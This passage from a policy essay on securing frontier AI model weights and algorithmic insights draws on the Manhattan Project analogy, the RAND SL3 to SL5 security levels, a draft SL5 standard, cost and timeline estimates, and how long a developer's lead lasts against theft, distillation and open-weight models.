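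Secrecy can also silence people the public needs to hear. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' objections to the military use of their work. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares the atomic scientists' warnings with those of today's AI researchers. The former OpenAI employees who criticised the company's security would have found it much harder to speak publicly about a classified project.

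The bomb project depended on foreign-born scientists, just as AI developers do today. A ban on foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but also Fermi, who built the first reactor, and Szilard, who helped persuade the government to start the project. It would have let in Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, who were all born in New York. The United States later revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme. Vetting needs to cover individual behaviour as well as nationality, and to continue after someone is hired.

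AI spies may have different motives from the atomic spies, most of whom believed in communism. The Soviets found that appeals to the good of the world worked better on them than money. An AI spy might act out of loyalty to a country, but a large payment or a chance to run a company could be enough. A state project could deter some potential spies with harsher penalties than Linwei Ding received for stealing Google's trade secrets, although Fuchs spied despite knowing the risk.

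Private capital is another large difference. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.75 per cent of a year's American GDP, all of it public money, so the government already owned the results. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* notes that people also made the comparison around the time the Pentagon's research agency announced $2 billion for AI over five years, which was only about 0.01 per cent of GDP. Today private investors pay for most frontier development and expect a return. DuPont gave up a profit it had not yet earned and was glad to leave. Anthropic's shareholders would be giving up control of a company that is already very valuable, and would want far more than DuPont's one-dollar fee in return.

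## What strong security costs, and how long it protects a lead

A legal duty to adopt strong security makes sense only if developers can afford to build that security and it protects something attackers couldn't soon get another way. A rival may match the best AI model within months without stealing anything. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with help from spies.

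### From SL3 to SL5

A developer can get most of the way to SL3 by applying good security practice thoroughly. To go further, it has to change how its staff work and what hardware they use, because states can exploit flaws that nobody else knows about. The table lists some of the requirements from RAND's 2024 report.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | Central, restricted storage | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |
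| Hardware | Security-minded purchasing | Confidential computing, when available | Formal proof that key components work as designed |
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Supervision of everyone who gets physical access |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

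*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remain in chip-level security. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, and chipmakers generally don't claim to stop physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer can't buy them in an emergency.

The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. It would put a developer's most sensitive research on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in sealed parts of that network, called weight enclaves, each within one facility. It would also require at least two authorised people to be present in the secure areas at all times, and an escort for everyone else.

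### Slower research and fewer customers

At many companies, a researcher can change a line of code and rerun a model within minutes. The draft standard bans this kind of interactive coding inside a weight enclave, where models are trained and researchers study their internal workings. The developer would have to test and sign all code before running it there. To limit the delay, the draft lets researchers try less thoroughly reviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, away from the weights.

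RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease this conflict by letting researchers use and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

Training across several sites may be harder to preserve. Under the draft, any transfer too large for an enclave's data limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible, and speculate that sites could instead exchange updates on disks once a day.

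Responding to a suspected attack is also expensive. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not handle the amount of data in an AI data centre, and that isolating a compromised system wastes computing time. If a $1 billion training run lasts 100 days, halting it for a day wastes about $10 million.

Serving customers conflicts with limits on outgoing data. A limit of one megabyte a second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, enough for roughly 19 million answers of 750 words. A service that sends a billion such answers a day needs about 52 megabytes a second. A thief who could use that whole connection would copy two terabytes of model weights in about 11 hours, instead of the 23 days it would take at one megabyte a second. The developer could split the traffic among 52 sites, each with a limit of one megabyte a second, but it would have 52 copies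 of the weights to guard.

The Task Force largely avoids this problem by designing its network for training and internal use. Its main example is a developer that is close to automating AI research and might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. That may be true one day, but a company that depends on sales today would lose much of its income if it kept its best model on such a network.

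Protecting algorithmic insights would disrupt work even more, because they are in so many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define levels of security for these insights. At the fourth level, a developer would restrict foreign travel, require staff to report some relationships, and ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, staff could not work on protected insights from home, and some might live on site. No one could work in more than one of the most secret areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts mostly agreed that these measures were burdensome but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them.

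### How much money and how many years

In 2024, the usual estimate was that reaching SL5 would take about five years. SecurityWeek and Jeffrey Ladish, in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, both took this figure from RAND's work, so they are not independent sources for it. Ladish said he didn't know whether it was right. He also guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, or more than $3 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion, but warned that this guess was not well calibrated.

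In 2025, IFP proposed a sprint of two to three years, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale secure data centres. As of March 2026, the SL5 Task Force aimed to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that chose SL5 would then need up to six months to activate it.

The newer estimates are shorter mainly because time has passed. The expected date has moved only from 2029 (five years from 2024) to 2028 (three years from 2025). Progress is clearest for data centres that only run finished models. In August 2026, RAND thought these could reach the top security level with proven technology. Training a model securely still looks much harder.

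All these figures are plans or expert guesses, since nobody is known to have built a full SL5 facility for frontier AI. None is a separate price for SL4, though SL4 is the next step for most developers. Anthropic could afford tens of billions of dollars, since it had up to about $211 billion in cash and short-term investments after its listing, but a smaller developer would need help.

Experts agree at least somewhat on what to build first. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank possible projects by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, such as new standards for testing and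 auditing, but their examples do not include the two hardware projects.

### The argument that security is hopeless

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in answer to people who think that AI companies can't protect their systems from the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He considers their view reasonable. An attacker needs only one route in, so a defender has to block every route. Iran closely guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, yet Israel and the United States sabotaged it.

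He also acknowledges that some security measures could destroy the lead they are meant to protect. No company could accept security that halved the speed of its research, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. Requiring a security clearance for everyone would exclude many foreigners whom American developers depend on.

In reply, Brundage proposes giving up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, because they leak too easily, and protecting the weights of the few most important models very well. Even researchers rarely need direct access to weights, so a developer can let people use a model without letting them copy it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly calls weights "uniquely defensible", because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone.

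He compares weights to the secret keys that secure websites rely on. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them every day. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a key is tiny and does one simple job, so it can stay inside a small, locked-down device. A frontier model runs on many chips at once and must exchange large amounts of data with the outside world.

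His narrower claim still seems right. The view that security is hopeless is much weaker against a plan to protect a few very large files than against a plan to protect everything a developer knows. Sharing the work would also reduce the cost. Brundage wants governments and charities to pay for open, well-documented software that gives staff safe access to weights, so that each company doesn't have to write its own.

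### How long a lead lasts

Even perfect security protects a model's abilities only until someone else develops them. For most attackers, that protection ends at the latest when an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has the same abilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks.

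The true lag may be longer, since a model can match another's test scores and still be worse at long, messy work. A closed developer may also use a model internally before releasing it. If it does so for three months, and an open-weight model catches up four months after the release, a thief who steals the weights on the first day of internal use is seven months ahead of everyone who waits for the open-weight model.

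Distillation, which needs only a closed model's answers, can shorten a developer's lead. Brundage thinks this is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, but he also thinks people exaggerate its effect. He had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model to make its own R1, and R1 was still worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. If distilled copies are usually worse, the original weights are still worth guarding. RAND recommends limiting how many answers one account can collect, which slows distillation, though an attacker can open more accounts.

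Stolen insights would shorten a lead too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, on top of a roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together, these make a 15-fold gain each year. Suppose a rival is four months behind in both algorithms and computing power, and steals all of the leader's insights. The rival would then be behind only in computing power, where the leader would have about 1.7 times as much. At a 15-fold yearly gain, that is a lag of about 2.4 months.

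So stealing every insight would remove about 40 per cent of the lead in this example, while stealing the weights would remove all of it for that model. The calculation uses rough growth rates and ignores differences in data and skill. A thief who stole the weights would fall behind again when the leader trained its next model. Some insights stay valuable for years, but others give an advantage for only a few weeks, and reorganising a whole company to protect those makes little sense.

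### When a few months are enough

A four-month delay is useful if defenders act during it. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. If its developer keeps the weights safe and gives defenders early access, they can fix many of those flaws before criminals get a similar model. Thieves who take the weights on the first day can attack before most of the flaws are fixed. Protecting the weights for the first few months is therefore much more useful than protecting them for the same length of time a year later.

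The delay is less useful against a danger that people can't fix quickly. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and a vaccine takes years to develop and stockpile, four months of secrecy mostly postpones the risk. The delay still prevents some attacks and gives governments time to prepare for the open-weight models that will follow.

Developers also can't wait for a dangerous model to appear before they prepare. The Task Force wants a developer to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. If open-weight models are four months behind, one might catch up before the developer finishes. A rule would therefore have to require the strongest protection before training, based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

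Rules that bind only closed developers can protect this head start but can't extend it. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, guarding the older closed one does little to protect the public. A sensible law would put the strictest duties on the newest models and let developers relax a model's protection once an open-weight equivalent exists. That would also keep costs down, because only a few models would need the most expensive protection at any time.

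Such a law would need to stop developers from publishing their weights to avoid the cost of guarding them. Lawmakers could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, but could not easily enforce this against a company in China.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative can drive people to tools that nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. This is only indirect evidence about weight security, because a developer can protect a model's weights and still let people use the model. The survey is more relevant if a developer protects a model by withdrawing it from customers, who may then turn to a less careful supplier.

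### Large firms and foreign rivals

Strict security duties could help the largest developers by driving out smaller ones, because a secure building costs about the same whoever uses it. Security that costs $1 billion a year takes 10 per cent of a $10 billion budget but half of a $2 billion one. The best remedy is to limit the strictest duties to developers of dangerous models and let smaller companies rent space in shared secure data centres. Even then, a small developer with a dangerous model would still have to pay, and might have to rent from a cloud company that competes with it.

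The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. An American rule slows only the companies it covers, and a lead of a few months leaves little room for delay. If security slows a developer's research by 10 per cent, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a four-month lead disappears in a little over three years. If it slows research by 50 per cent, the same lead disappears in eight months.

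Theft of a model's weights can erase a developer's whole lead at once. If that lead is four months, security that slows research by 10 per cent, or 1.2 months a year, saves more time on average than it loses when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points. Security that slows research by 50 per cent can never save more than it loses, because the developer loses six months a year to protect a four-month lead.

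This test is harsh because it counts only the developer's lead and ignores the harm that thieves might do to everyone else. It also treats the loss of one model as the loss of the whole lead, which may exaggerate the damage from theft. Still, it suggests that the effect on research speed matters more than the price of the equipment, and that a government should measure this effect before making SL5 compulsory.

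IFP proposes building the tools now and deciding later when to use them. Designing better chips and testing secure data centres doesn't slow anyone's research, and it may make SL5 much less disruptive when developers need it. But developers may keep putting off the decision because a rival is always close behind.

### Whether better security speeds up the race

If a rival can steal the winner's model, winning the race to build the most powerful AI is worth less and losing is less bad. Good security lets the winner keep its advantage for longer, which gives each country a stronger reason to win. So a security policy meant to reduce danger could, in principle, encourage countries to take more risks.

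But weak security also encourages haste. A developer that expects spies to copy its model within weeks can't safely pause for more testing, because the thief will keep developing the model in the meantime. Stronger security would make a pause possible. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are probably less likely than its developer to use it carefully.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. As long as open-weight models are only a few months behind, better protection for weights can't make winning the race much more valuable, so its effect on racing is probably small. The worry would be more serious if one country could also keep its insights secret for years, or if a model could improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months was decisive. Stealing the model would then be far more dangerous too, and governments would need both better security and an agreement to limit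 the race.
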